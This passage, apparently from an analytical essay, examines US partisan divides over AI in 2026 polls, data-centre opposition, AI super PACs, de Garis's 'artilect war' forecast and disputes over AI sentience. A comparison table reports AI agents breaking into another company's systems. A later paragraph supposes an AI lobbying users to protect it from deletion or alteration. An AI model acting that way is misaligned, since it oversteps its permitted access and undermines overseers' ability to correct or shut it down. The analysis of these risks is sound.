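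Trust moved in a similar way. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports a survey of 5,119 adults conducted between 17 and 23 February 2026. Among Democrats, the share with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 54% in 2024 to 74%, while among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys, so these answers probably reflect who was in charge as much as what people thought of AI. But a gap also opened over AI companies, which did not change hands. About 60% in each party doubted in 2024 that companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans in 2026.

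Other pollsters asked more directly what the government should do. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 adults from 16 June to 19 July 2026, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points. Respondents said whether the government had regulated AI too little, too much or about enough, and whether they opposed or supported building new data centres in their own area. Data centres are the large computer buildings on which AI runs. The University of Georgia asked 1,000 likely voters in that state, by telephone from 7 to 15 October, whether the government should do more to regulate AI or leave companies to regulate themselves (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *AJC poll*, 2026). YouGov (2026) found at the end of May that majorities in both parties thought AI was developing too fast.

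| Pollster and 2026 date | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, May–June | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | AI will affect the US negatively over 10 years | 41% | 36% | 5 |
| Pew Research Center, June | AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 75% | 68% | 7 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Oppose new data centres in their area | 69% | 54% | 15 |
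| The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, October, Georgia only | Government should do more to regulate | 82% | 61% | 21 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Government has done too little to regulate | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, October, Georgia only | Oppose more data centres | 79% | 47% | 32 |

In these polls Democrats and Republicans expect similar things from AI and differ more over what the government should do. In a survey of this size, sampling error could explain a five-point gap but not a 20-point one. Even so, most people in both parties usually choose the same answer. The sorted country in the example above has a gap of 80 points. The parties did sort on climate change, which 78% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans called a major threat in a 2022 Pew survey.

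One later poll suggests a wider division. The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, including about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (8 October 2026). The gap between the parties was about 25 points, compared with 5 when YouGov asked the question. The Republican share may have fallen over the summer, or the two pollsters may have reached different kinds of Republicans. About 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll, including most people in both parties, thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

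### Whether opinion is moving to the extremes

The polls show little sign of issue polarisation. The Annenberg centre asked largely the same people the same questions in February and March and again in June and July, and 1,241 of them answered both times. The share expecting AI's effect on the country to be very positive went from 7% to 8%, and the share expecting it to be very negative went from 22% to 21%. About a third each time expected good and bad in equal measure.

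Opinion on data centres became more intense as it shifted towards opposition. Strong opposition to local construction rose from 31% to 44%, while strong support fell from 7% to 5%. Total opposition grew by about 12 points in four months. It rose more among Republicans, from 39% to 54%, than among Democrats, from 57% to 69%, which slightly narrowed the gap between the parties.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) also finds a shift towards pessimism over a longer period, without a matching rise in enthusiasm. The share of Americans who said AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, returning to about its 2023 level. In 2026, 9% said it does more good than harm, and 52% said it does equal amounts of both.

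Opinion divides more sharply by AI use than by party. In the Annenberg survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. That 25-point gap is five times the gap between Democrats and Republicans. Some of the gap must arise because people who dislike AI have a reason to avoid it. Age matters as well, with 47% of adults under 30 expecting harm compared with 30% of those aged 65 or over, even though young adults are more likely to use AI.

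*Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that half of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025, and that concern was lower in many of 24 other countries. The median in Pew's international survey that year was about a third, and about one in six South Korean adults were more concerned than excited. Pew Research Center (2025) found that 44% of Americans trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not. Americans were similarly divided over the European Union, and far fewer trusted China. The international figures are national averages, not broken down by party, so the evidence of sorting applies only to the United States.

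### Feelings about people on the other side

None of these results measures dislike of people who take the opposite view of AI. The nearest evidence concerns institutions. The Washington Times (2026), drawing on the Axios Harris ranking of company reputations, reports that Republicans and Democrats had roughly the same opinion of AI companies in 2024, but that Democrats' opinion was much worse by 2026. However, someone can distrust OpenAI without disliking a neighbour who uses its products. Two-thirds of adults in the AP-NORC poll also disapproved of Donald Trump's handling of AI, but many of them would disapprove of his handling of most issues.

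A poll could easily measure this hostility by asking respondents to rate "people who want to ban advanced AI" and "people who want to develop AI as fast as possible" on the 0-to-100 scale, alongside Democrats and Republicans for comparison. Without such a question, nobody can say whether AI has produced any affective polarisation of its own. Surveys have documented strong dislike between the parties for decades. That dislike could spread to AI if the parties took opposite sides, and this would look different from hostility that began with AI.

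Hostility can also grow around a single issue that divides the parties internally. The political scientists Sara Hobolt, Thomas Leeper and James Tilley found that after Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, many people came to think of themselves as Leavers or Remainers. Both groups cut across the Conservative and Labour parties, and they disliked and stereotyped each other about as much as supporters of rival parties did. However, voters in the referendum had to choose one of two sides on a single day, and no AI question has required that nationally.

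### Opposition to data centres

The largest organised movement connected with AI in the United States is local opposition to data centres. Data Center Watch, a research group that tracks it, counted opposition groups in 49 states in the first quarter of 2026. The number of groups more than doubled that quarter (Data Center Watch, *Q1 2026*, 2026), from 396 at the end of 2025 (Fortune, 2026, reporting on the same research) to 833 (a second Data Center Watch page, 2026). At least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, were delayed or cancelled in the same quarter.

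The number of groups then almost stopped growing. Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) gives a later estimate of 843 groups, spread across every state except Hawaii. The number rose by 437 in one quarter and by 10 in the next, which suggests that the early months of 2026 were exceptional, or that part of the jump came from a more complete count. Opponents remained active after the number levelled off, and held 142 protests in 42 states over one July weekend.

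These groups are a poor measure of how many people have joined a camp in the AI dispute, because residents complain mainly about water, noise, land and electricity bills, and many would object to any large industrial building. Opponents in the Georgia poll gave the environment and local quality of life as leading reasons. Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026) reports that some commentators in the energy industry accuse national environmental funders of paying for apparently spontaneous groups, and that a Utah developer claimed opponents had come in by bus. A movement this large may well receive some national money, but that can hardly account for more than 300 local bans and moratoriums, or for the hundreds of people who filled a council meeting in New Brunswick, New Jersey, over a fairly small project.

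The movement brings together people who disagree about most other things. A Colorado Republican and a Florida Democrat sponsored a bill to make data centres pay for the electricity grid improvements they require, and a House of Representatives committee approved it 52 to 0 in July. Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, both on the left of Democratic politics, instead proposed a national moratorium on data centres. The parties therefore disagree more about remedies than about whether residents have a grievance.

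### Super PACs and the 2026 midterms

Wealthy people in the technology industry took opposite sides in the congressional elections of 3 November 2026 through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, whose backers include Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, wants light federal regulation. Public First, whose donors include Anthropic and others concerned about AI safety, wants stricter rules. A central dispute between such groups, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, is whether a national law should override state laws.

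NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the totals and results, with two of Leading the Future's races still undecided when it appeared:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 | 10 |

On these numbers Leading the Future won 85% of its races and Public First 59%, but the comparison is weak evidence of which message voters preferred. Leading the Future funded many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway, some of whom had hardly any record on AI. Its largest general election bet was more than $4.1 million on Darline Graham, a Republican who lost her Senate race in heavily Republican South Carolina. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans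 backed by AI super PACs lost, which is consistent with 41 victories only if it means the closer contests.

The most expensive fight took place inside one party. Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who had written a state law regulating AI, ran in a Democratic primary for Congress and lost in June. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge (2026) tracked the two networks' spending for The Intercept in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* and described a change of tactics after a backlash in both parties. According to a summary of his figures in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on the Bores race, and only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general-election races. Leading the Future also sent more than $30 million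 through new Delaware companies, which a watchdog group says breaks disclosure rules, so the public totals may not show who paid for what.

Both networks support Democratic and Republican candidates. Leading the Future has a Republican arm, American Mission, and a Democratic arm, Think Big. Public First helped elect Scott Wiener, a Democrat who wrote a California AI law, and also backed Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah who has proposed legislation on nuclear risks from AI. A smaller group, Guardrails Alliance, opposes candidates whom the AI industry supports. It campaigned against a Democrat in California and a Republican in Montana, both of whom lost.

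The AI industry's political spending won little obedience from politicians. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and then supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. Brockman withdrew from a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested against the group's part in defeating Bores. Two-thirds of voters told the NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, expects members of Congress to fear these voters more than the industry's money. However, blocking a law is easier than passing one, so Leading the Future may still benefit from a candidate who does nothing for it.

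### Allies across party lines

Sociologists have long argued that conflicts are milder when they divide people along different lines. Lewis Coser made this case in *The Functions of Social Conflict* (1956), building on the German sociologist Georg Simmel. When a society has many separate disputes, each involves only part of a person's life, and opponents in one may need each other's help in the next. If every dispute separates the same two groups, each new quarrel adds to the last and the society may split in two. Seymour Martin Lipset applied a similar idea to individuals in *Political Man* (1960), arguing that people whose party, church and workplace pull them in different directions tend to feel less strongly about politics and have friends on the other side whom they would not want to harm or silence.

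In the unsorted country above, supporters of regulation in either party have 25 allies in the other. In the sorted country, the 45 supporters in Party A have only 5 allies in Party B, and those 5 risk looking like traitors to their own side. The political scientist Lilliana Mason has found that Americans whose religion, race and ideology all match their party become angrier at opponents than people with more mixed identities, even when their opinions on policy are no more extreme.

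Coser's and Lipset's argument has two difficulties. First, people under cross-pressure often withdraw from politics, as Diana Mutz found in research on Americans with politically mixed circles of friends, so moderates may leave the dispute to the most committed. Second, a cross-cutting dispute may make party conflict milder and still become bitter itself. The question of EU membership cut across the old parties in Britain, but Leavers and Remainers still became hostile to each other.

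Divisions over AI in American politics currently cut across party lines. Trump opposes a slowdown, while other Republicans, including Donalds, favour state regulation. Sanders wants a moratorium, while Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat whom Leading the Future supported, stresses innovation and competitiveness. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a Republican budget bill. Ordinary Republicans are also divided. In the Annenberg survey, 58% of them thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, 31% about the right amount and 9% too much.

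### Whether voters will follow their leaders

The opposite forecast is that these alliances will not last, because voters will copy their party's leaders once the leaders take clear sides. John Zaller set out the theory in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). Most people lack firm views on most policies and form their answers from what they have recently heard from sources they trust. When leaders of both parties agree, people who follow politics closely move towards the common position. When leaders disagree, those same people move apart first, because they hear their own side's message most often.

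Experiments have found that this influence can be strong. In 2003 the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen gave liberal and conservative students a description of either a generous or a harsh welfare plan and told them which party supported it. The students preferred whichever plan their own party was said to favour, even when it contradicted their usual principles, and they denied that the endorsement had influenced them. Party endorsements may sway students reading about an unfamiliar plan in a laboratory more than residents whose electricity bills have gone up.

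Opinions about AI look changeable enough for leaders to influence. In the Annenberg survey, people's answers about AI's effect on the country had a correlation of 0.64 with their answers four months later, and for answers about data centres the correlation was 0.55. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same relative position. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises forecasts about AI that take present attitudes for granted. He argues that competing interpretations of the technology can create new coalitions and political demands, though he does not claim that these would follow party lines.

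Some of the polling fits Zaller's theory well. Liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans, who are on average the most politically engaged members of their parties, moved apart while moderates stayed where they were. The share of Republicans who thought AI was advancing too fast was also much lower in the AP-NORC poll than in YouGov's earlier one, and Trump spoke strongly against slowing AI in September. But in Pew's data, Republican concern about AI began falling between 2023 and 2024, before he returned to office, so his influence cannot be the whole explanation.

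Republican voters have not followed Trump on regulation. In late September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord under which the companies would police themselves. A few weeks later, 61% of Georgia Republicans preferred more government regulation to letting companies regulate themselves. Trump also said that communities opposing data centres "want to end up being backwards and poor", although opposition to the centres among Republicans nationally had already risen to 54% by July. Gallup found that Republicans' trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41% to 35% in a year, though they remained the most trusting group.

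So far, party loyalty seems to influence how Americans feel about AI in general more than what they want done about it. This could change if voters came to see AI as one party's issue. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, from September 2026, gives Democrats a significant advantage with voters on AI, whereas the AP-NORC poll found that few adults thought either party handled it better. Dozens of Democrats won in November on platforms hostile to the technology industry. Their wins give other Democrats a reason to copy them, and Republican leaders a reason either to compete for the same voters or to defend the industry. If Zaller is right, the gap on regulation should widen quickly if the 2028 presidential candidates take opposite positions, and the most attentive voters should move first.

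The Senate's rules discourage such a division. Most bills need 60 of its 100 votes, and neither party usually has that many seats. While this rule lasts, supporters of a federal AI law need allies in the other party. Leading the Future's spokesman has advised them to build a broad coalition.

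## Forecasts of war and social rupture over machine minds

Two academics have predicted divisions over AI far deeper than those now visible in American politics. Hugo de Garis, an Australian AI researcher, expects billions of people to die in a war over whether to build vastly superhuman machines. In an interview quoted by Undark (2025), Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics who studies animal minds, warned of "huge social ruptures" over whether AI systems can feel. Both forecasts rest on several premises, some much stronger than others.

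### De Garis's "artilect war"

De Garis trained as a physicist and then worked in Japan, Belgium, the United States and China on "artificial brains", networks of simulated nerve cells that he developed through random change and selection. He had the main idea by 1989, when he wrote the essay that de Garis (1990) published as *The 21st. Century Artilect*. The fullest version is a book, which de Garis (2001) drafted as *The Artilect War* and published in 2005. He summarised it in a 2008 conference paper, also called *The Artilect War*. An "artilect", short for artificial intellect, is a machine of godlike intelligence. His argument has four premises:

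1. *People can build artilects.* He expected computers to store one bit of information on a single atom by about 2020. A hand-held object has about 10²⁴ atoms, and if each switched 10¹⁵ times a second, the object would perform roughly 10⁴⁰ operations a second (he rounds up from 10³⁹). He puts the human brain at 10¹⁶, from 10¹¹ nerve cells with 10⁴ connections each, signalling up to ten times a second. The object would therefore be about 10²⁴ times faster than a brain.
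2. *Humanity will split over whether to do it.* "Cosmists" will see building artilects as a religious duty and the next step in evolution. "Terrans" will refuse any risk that artilects might exterminate humanity. A third group, "Cyborgs", will want to add artificial parts to their own brains, and Terrans will treat them as Cosmists. When he asked lecture audiences to vote, he expected about 10% to be Cosmists, but the result was usually between 40% and 60%.
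3. *Each side will think the stakes are worth killing for.* Terrans will accept killing a few million Cosmists to save billions of people. The most fanatical Cosmists will value one artilect above a trillion trillion humans. Terrans will also have to strike before artilects become too strong to defeat, and Cosmists will see this coming and arm themselves.
4. *Modern weapons will make the death toll enormous.* He counts 1 million deaths in the Napoleonic wars, 20 million in the First World War and 50–100 million in the Second. Continuing the line to the late twenty-first century gives billions, which he calls "gigadeath".

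The two versions differ on how the war begins. In the book, household robots improve every year until some disaster, such as a robot poisoning its owners, turns the public against them. Governments ban further progress, and Cosmists secretly build artilects on an asteroid, using a mining company as a front. People on Earth find out, and each side threatens to destroy the other. In the 2008 paper, Terrans take over a world government and start a purge. De Garis thinks these details matter little because most scenarios end in a major war, but every scenario depends on the same four premises.

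He describes himself as privately a Cosmist and publicly a Terran, who wants artilects to exist but thinks people should have the chance to stop them.

### The machines and the two sides

The hardware forecast did not come true. IBM researchers stored one bit on a single atom in 2017, but only in a laboratory at a temperature near absolute zero, and no computer on sale in 2020 came close. De Garis also accepts that speed is different from intelligence. He thought that engineers would have to copy the brain and doubted that they would reach human-level intelligence within 50 years. Developers instead made rapid progress by training neural networks on huge amounts of text. His forecast of war does not depend on these predictions, because a war could start if enough people believed that dangerous machines were close, even if no machine was a trillion trillion times faster than people. He was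 closer to right about unpredictability. He argued that engineers who evolve a circuit instead of designing it cannot foresee how it will behave, and developers have much the same difficulty with models that learn from data.

The lecture votes are poor evidence of an even split. People who attend a talk on godlike machines are unusual, and raising a hand commits them to nothing. In a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, an American research group, 63% of US adults supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. De Garis expects fear to bring most people to the Terran side, which is hard to reconcile with his worry that an even split will make the conflict more bitter. A small group could still provoke a conflict if it controlled the technology.

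Some people do hold views close to Cosmism. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of modern AI, has argued that humanity should prepare for AI to succeed it and should not fear this. But most accelerationists promise that AI will make humans richer and healthier, and few would knowingly accept extinction. Laboratory leaders, who fear what they build, fit neither side well. De Garis expected such mixed feelings and thought they explained why the issue was so divisive. Lipset's argument about cross-pressures suggests instead that people drawn to both sides will be reluctant to fight for either.

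### Whether one side must convert the other

De Garis thinks a few hundred gifted people could build artilects if others left them alone, so Cosmists do not need converts. Terrans do not need converts either, but they need everyone to obey a ban, because one successful project anywhere could kill them all. Coexistence is therefore harder for the two camps than for two religions, whose members can share a town once they stop caring how their neighbours pray.

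*Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (Finney, 1997) discusses the roboticist Hans Moravec's suggestion that AI systems living in space might leave the Earth alone for a time. De Garis's Terrans reply that artilects could always come back.

However, a ban requires inspectors and penalties, and governments enforce most bans without a war. De Garis feared that people might one day build artilects in their basements, and that only a police state could stop them. The most advanced models of 2026 need data centres that cost billions of dollars and use as much electricity as a city, so inspectors could easily find the sites. His premise would be stronger if the cost fell so far that small groups could do the same work in secret.

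### Whether high stakes produce armies

Millions of people feared nuclear war during the Cold War, but they never raised an army against the governments that owned the weapons. Somebody who expects a technology to kill everyone still has to ask whether attacking its makers would stop it, and may find a treaty that binds every country more promising. The economist Mancur Olson described another obstacle in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Everybody would benefit if a catastrophe were averted, including those who stayed at home, so each person has a reason to leave the danger and expense to others. Armed movements usually overcome this with pay, territory, discipline or the need to defend their members from attack, but Terrans scattered across every country would have few of these.

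The transhumanist writer Giulio Prisco argued that education and civilisation are making people gentler, so Cosmists would not start hostilities. Abbott (2012) criticises this passage in *Transhumanism's Dark Side*. Even if Prisco is right about Cosmists, his argument does not rule out war, because de Garis expects the Terrans to strike first.

De Garis's forecast of war is more plausible if countries take sides, because governments already have armies. But he also argues that rivalry between China and the United States will commit both defence ministries to building intelligent machines. If he is right, the two strongest countries will both be Cosmist, and a war between them would be about who leads in AI, not whether to build it.

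His argument for a first strike does apply to governments. Theorists of war call the difficulty a commitment problem, in which no deal holds because one side will later be strong enough to break it. Governments have not always responded to it with war. The United States was far ahead of the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons for years after 1945, and the mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking before the gap closed, but American presidents refused. In 1981 Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor, killing about a dozen people, but the raid did not lead to a war between the two countries. Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy an unauthorised data centre by airstrike. That proposal is much closer to the Israeli raid than to a purge of millions, though bombing a nuclear power's data centres would carry a far greater risk of war.

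### Too fast or too slow

De Garis calls the years between the first signs of machine intelligence and its explosive growth the "climbing time". If it is shorter than about five years, he expects no artilect war, because people will not have time to form sides. Humans may instead fight a war against machines, which he thinks they would have no chance of winning. He considers ten years long enough for a war between humans, and he expected the climbing time to last decades.

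Very slow progress could also prevent the war. De Garis lists eight ways humanity might avoid catastrophe. In one, people get used to machines that improve gradually and eventually leave the planet. He calls this plausible but rejects it because Terran leaders would not take the risk. Elsewhere he writes that people adapt to a constant threat and put warnings out of their minds, and leaders may do the same.

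The war could therefore happen only if AI progress were slow enough for armies to form but fast enough to keep people frightened. It would probably also take a disaster while the machines were dangerous but could still be defeated. By the end of 2026, four years after the release of ChatGPT, people had formed organised camps but no armies. If AI soon takes over most AI research, as many safety researchers expect, there may be too little time for the later stages. If progress slows, the public may lose interest before they begin.

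### What has happened since 2023

The early stages of the forecast have partly come true, but in a different order than in his book. The table compares his main steps with events up to the end of 2026.

| Step that de Garis predicted | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Specialists argue, then the public joins in | This has happened |
| Political parties form around the question | No large party has formed; rival super PACs support candidates in both main US parties |
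| Opponents attack companies and their leaders | Two US attacks in April 2026 killed nobody, and analysts found no organisation behind them |
| A machine does something alarming | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems |
| Governments ban more intelligent machines | No government has done so; six US companies signed a voluntary accord |
| Builders go into hiding | They work openly, often with government support |
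| Opponents launch an armed first strike | Nothing comparable has happened |

He deserves credit for predicting sabotage and attacks on executives when few people took the subject seriously. But these were the easiest steps to predict, since many bitter disputes lead a few people to commit occasional attacks. The steps that would make this dispute a war, beginning with a ban that the builders defy, have not happened.

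### How many would die

His figures imply that deaths in the largest wars doubled about every 21 years between 1815 and 1945, assuming the Second World War killed 75 million people. At that rate, a war in 2090 would kill about 9 billion people, nearly everyone the United Nations expects to be alive then. However, historians usually estimate that the Napoleonic wars killed several million people, and starting from 4 million reduces the total for 2090 to about 2 billion. The forecast therefore depends heavily on one old estimate. His trend also implies that a major war today would kill more than a billion people, but no war since 1945 has killed a tenth as many people as the Second World War.

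A 2022 study led by the climate scientist Lili Xia estimated that more than 5 billion people could starve after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia, because soot would block sunlight and ruin harvests. De Garis's figure is therefore possible for a war between nuclear powers, but it is not evidence of how likely such a war is. Fear of those losses is one reason nuclear powers have avoided fighting each other directly.

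### Birch's forecast of social ruptures

Birch made his forecast in an interview published in the *Guardian* on 17 November 2024, after a group of experts predicted that AI would become conscious, meaning that it would have experiences of its own, by 2035. Mind Matters' *Philosopher warns of social conflict over AI consciousness* summarises the interview. Birch expects some people to believe that AI systems are *sentient*, meaning that they have feelings such as pain or pleasure, and that everyone else is cruelly exploiting them. He expects others to think that these people are deluding themselves, but he does not predict a war.

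His forecast depends on AI systems seeming sentient to some people but not to others, with no test that can settle the matter. It also depends on each side seeing a moral failing in the other and caring enough to act. In *What if AI becomes conscious?*, Birch (2025) notes that more and more people form social relationships with AI systems, and that calls to protect these systems by law may soon follow. He thinks that nobody should dismiss the possibility of conscious AI too quickly, but that society is not ready for it.

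Survey answers about AI sentience depend heavily on the question. In a 2024 study, the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming asked 300 Americans to rate how capable ChatGPT was of having experiences. About 67% gave it more than the lowest rating, and frequent users rated it higher. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey, 20% of US adults believed that some AI systems were already sentient. Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and colleagues asked for probabilities. The median member of the American public gave a 5% chance that AI with subjective experience existed in 2024, and the median AI researcher gave 1%. A person who answers 5% would probably be among the 67% in the first study but not among the 20% in the second. The surveys are therefore consistent with most of the public thinking that AI feelings are possible but unlikely.

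For 2034, the median estimates rose to 30% among the public and 25% among researchers. Experts who study the question are more confident about the longer term. Caviola and the philosopher Brad Saad asked a panel of them about "digital minds", computer systems with experiences of their own. Caviola said in an interview, PRISM's *A Future with Digital Minds?*, that the panel put the chance that such minds are possible in principle at 90% and the chance that somebody will create them at 73%. These figures may be too high, because people who take the idea seriously are more likely to work on it.

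### Suleyman's warning

In *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argues that within two or three years developers could combine existing abilities to build a system that appears conscious. It would speak fluently and with empathy, remember past conversations, claim to have experiences, and pursue goals with little supervision. Even if it felt nothing, some users would conclude that it could suffer and would campaign for its rights. Suleyman writes that this would add a "chaotic new axis of division" to a world already quarrelling over identity and rights.

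Suleyman wants companies to avoid building such systems, and he calls research on the welfare of AI models "premature, and frankly dangerous". He opposes arguments like that of the philosophers Sebo and Long, who hold that humans owe moral consideration to any being with a non-negligible chance of being conscious, and that some AI systems will have such a chance by 2030. If both premises are true, humans will owe those systems moral consideration, so a critic has to reject one of the premises. Suleyman sees no sign of consciousness in present systems. He also fears that the research will strengthen people's delusions, but this would not show that the systems feel nothing.

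Suleyman also calls the arrival of these systems inevitable, but says they will appear only if someone engineers them. Both claims can be true if competition drives some company to build them. *Will disagreement about AI rights lead to societal conflict* likewise predicts that developers will build some AI systems to trigger empathy or claim sentience, and that experts are unlikely to agree on which systems are sentient. Companies already differ on AI welfare. In August 2025, the month Suleyman's essay appeared, Anthropic gave some of its models the ability to end abusive conversations, partly in case the models' welfare matters.

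### Laws against AI personhood

Several American states have denied AI legal personhood, the ability to hold rights and duties under the law, such as the right to own property or sue. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred its courts and agencies from recognising AI as a person in 2024. In 2025 an Ohio legislator introduced a bill that would declare AI systems non-sentient and forbid anyone to marry one.

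These laws are weak evidence of a rupture, because no large movement for AI rights existed when legislators passed them. The earlier ones partly targeted campaigns to give rivers, lakes and animals legal rights. In 2017, the European Parliament had instead asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons", mainly to settle who pays for damage. More than 150 experts objected, and the Commission did not adopt the idea.

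Personhood and consciousness are also separate questions. The law treats companies as persons although they feel nothing, and it protects dogs, which feel pain, from cruelty without making them persons. Legislators could likewise protect AI systems from cruelty without letting them own property or vote. Asking only whether AI is a person would hide this possible compromise.

### Lessons from animals and reasons for indifference

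*What will society think about AI consciousness?* (Caviola, Sebo and Birch, 2025) uses attitudes to animals to identify psychological, social and economic influences on how people will see AI. The comparison suggests that believing a being has feelings often has little effect on how people treat it. Birch (2025) observes in *Why is animal consciousness controversial?* that people do not seriously doubt that their pets are sentient, even if the pet is a fish or a tarantula. Yet people slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for food. Most meat-eaters and vegetarians live together peacefully. Animal rights activists have sometimes broken into laboratories and threatened researchers, but the issue has not split any country.

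Using an animal also seems to change what people think of it. In a 2010 experiment by the psychologists Steve Loughnan, Nick Haslam and Brock Bastian, people who had just eaten dried beef rated the moral status of cows lower than people who had eaten nuts did. Tobias Leenaert, who writes on animal advocacy, argues that people find it easier to think clearly about beings they do not use, and to protect them by law. He cites Happy, an elephant in a New York zoo whose lawyers asked the courts to recognise her as a person. The state's highest court refused in 2022, partly because of the vast consequences for society. Judges would have an even stronger reason to refuse personhood to an AI in a country whose offices and hospitals depended on such systems.

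There are other reasons to expect indifference. Software has no body that visibly suffers, and a person who thinks chatbots are conscious can usually stop using them without coming into conflict with anyone. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in August 2025, users who had become attached to it protested online, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. The dispute was between a company and its customers, and most people could ignore it.

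The strongest reason to doubt the comparison with animals is that they cannot argue their own case. An AI system could ask millions of users for protection, in their own languages and with knowledge of their personal lives. Companies could train their systems not to do this, but a company whose customers want a devoted companion might choose not to. Rights would also become expensive if they stopped owners from copying, altering or deleting a system they relied on. A private difference of opinion could then become a dispute over property. American slavery is the extreme example of a moral dispute that ended in war. The enslavers had enormous wealth at stake and controlled state governments that could raise armies. Supporters and opponents of AI rights do not live in separate territories, although whole countries could one day take opposite positions.

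### How the two divisions would combine

People can disagree about building advanced AI and about its moral status separately, which gives four positions:

| | AI systems may have feelings that matter | AI systems are only tools |
|---|---|---|
| Build advanced AI | De Garis's Cosmists; some staff at AI companies | Suleyman |
| Stop or restrict it | People who fear creating machines that suffer | Many people worried about jobs or safety |

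The philosopher Thomas Metzinger belongs in the lower left of the table. In 2021 he proposed a ban until 2050 on research that risks creating artificial consciousness, because it could cause suffering on a huge scale. Many Americans seem to share part of this view. The Sentience Institute found that 69% supported banning the development of sentient AI and 38% supported legal rights for it if it existed. These figures total 107%, so at least 7% must support both, allowing for sampling error. Advocates for AI welfare and campaigners against extinction risk could be allies on the question of whether to create such machines at all.

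Safety researchers and supporters of AI rights would be more likely to become opponents over control of systems that already exist. Safety researchers want to monitor AI systems, retrain them and switch them off, and people who believe a system is conscious may see these measures as surveillance, brainwashing and killing. De Garis expected the divisions over safety and rights to coincide. One of his correspondents suggested placing an artilect in front of a mirror and destroying it if it recognised itself, and he replied that many Cosmists would call this murder. If most supporters of AI rights came to agree, MIRI's proposed international "off switch" would divide people over both safety and rights.

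## Disputes that cannot be split: evidence from religious wars

If one group wants to build superintelligence and another wants nobody ever to build it, no policy gives both what they want. Many Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century France thought that no policy on the kingdom's religion could satisfy both sides, and they fought eight wars in 36 years. Political scientists call an issue indivisible when the sides believe it cannot be shared or split. They disagree about whether indivisibility itself causes wars, or whether wars happen because neither side can trust the other to keep a bargain.

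### The bargaining model of war

War is hard to explain because it destroys things both sides value. If they could foresee the result, they could agree to it in advance and avoid the destruction. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks what stops them, leaving aside leaders who are irrational or who make other people suffer the losses.

Suppose that countries A and B both claim a province worth 100 units. If they fight, A will win all of it with probability 0.6, and each country will lose 10 units in the fighting. A can expect 50 from war (0.6 × 100, less 10) and B can expect 30 (0.4 × 100, less 10). Any peaceful split that gives A between 50 and 70, and B the rest, leaves both better off than war. The range is 20 units wide because the two countries would lose 20 units in total by fighting, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

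Unequal strength shifts this range but does not remove it. If A's chance of winning rose to 0.9, its share would have to be between 80 and 100. B would get little from such a deal, but it would do no better by fighting.

Fearon gives three reasons why rational leaders could still fail to agree. The first is private information. If both countries feel sure of winning, each expects 90 from a war, and no split of 100 can satisfy both. They could share what they know about their armies, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, so neither believes the other. The second is a commitment problem, the difficulty behind de Garis's argument for a first strike. The third is an indivisible prize. If the whole province must go to A, B receives nothing, although it could expect 30 from fighting. If it must go to B, A gives up an expected 50. The country left with nothing prefers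 war unless it expects very heavy damage from fighting (more than 40 units for B, or more than 60 for A).

### Drawing lots for the prize

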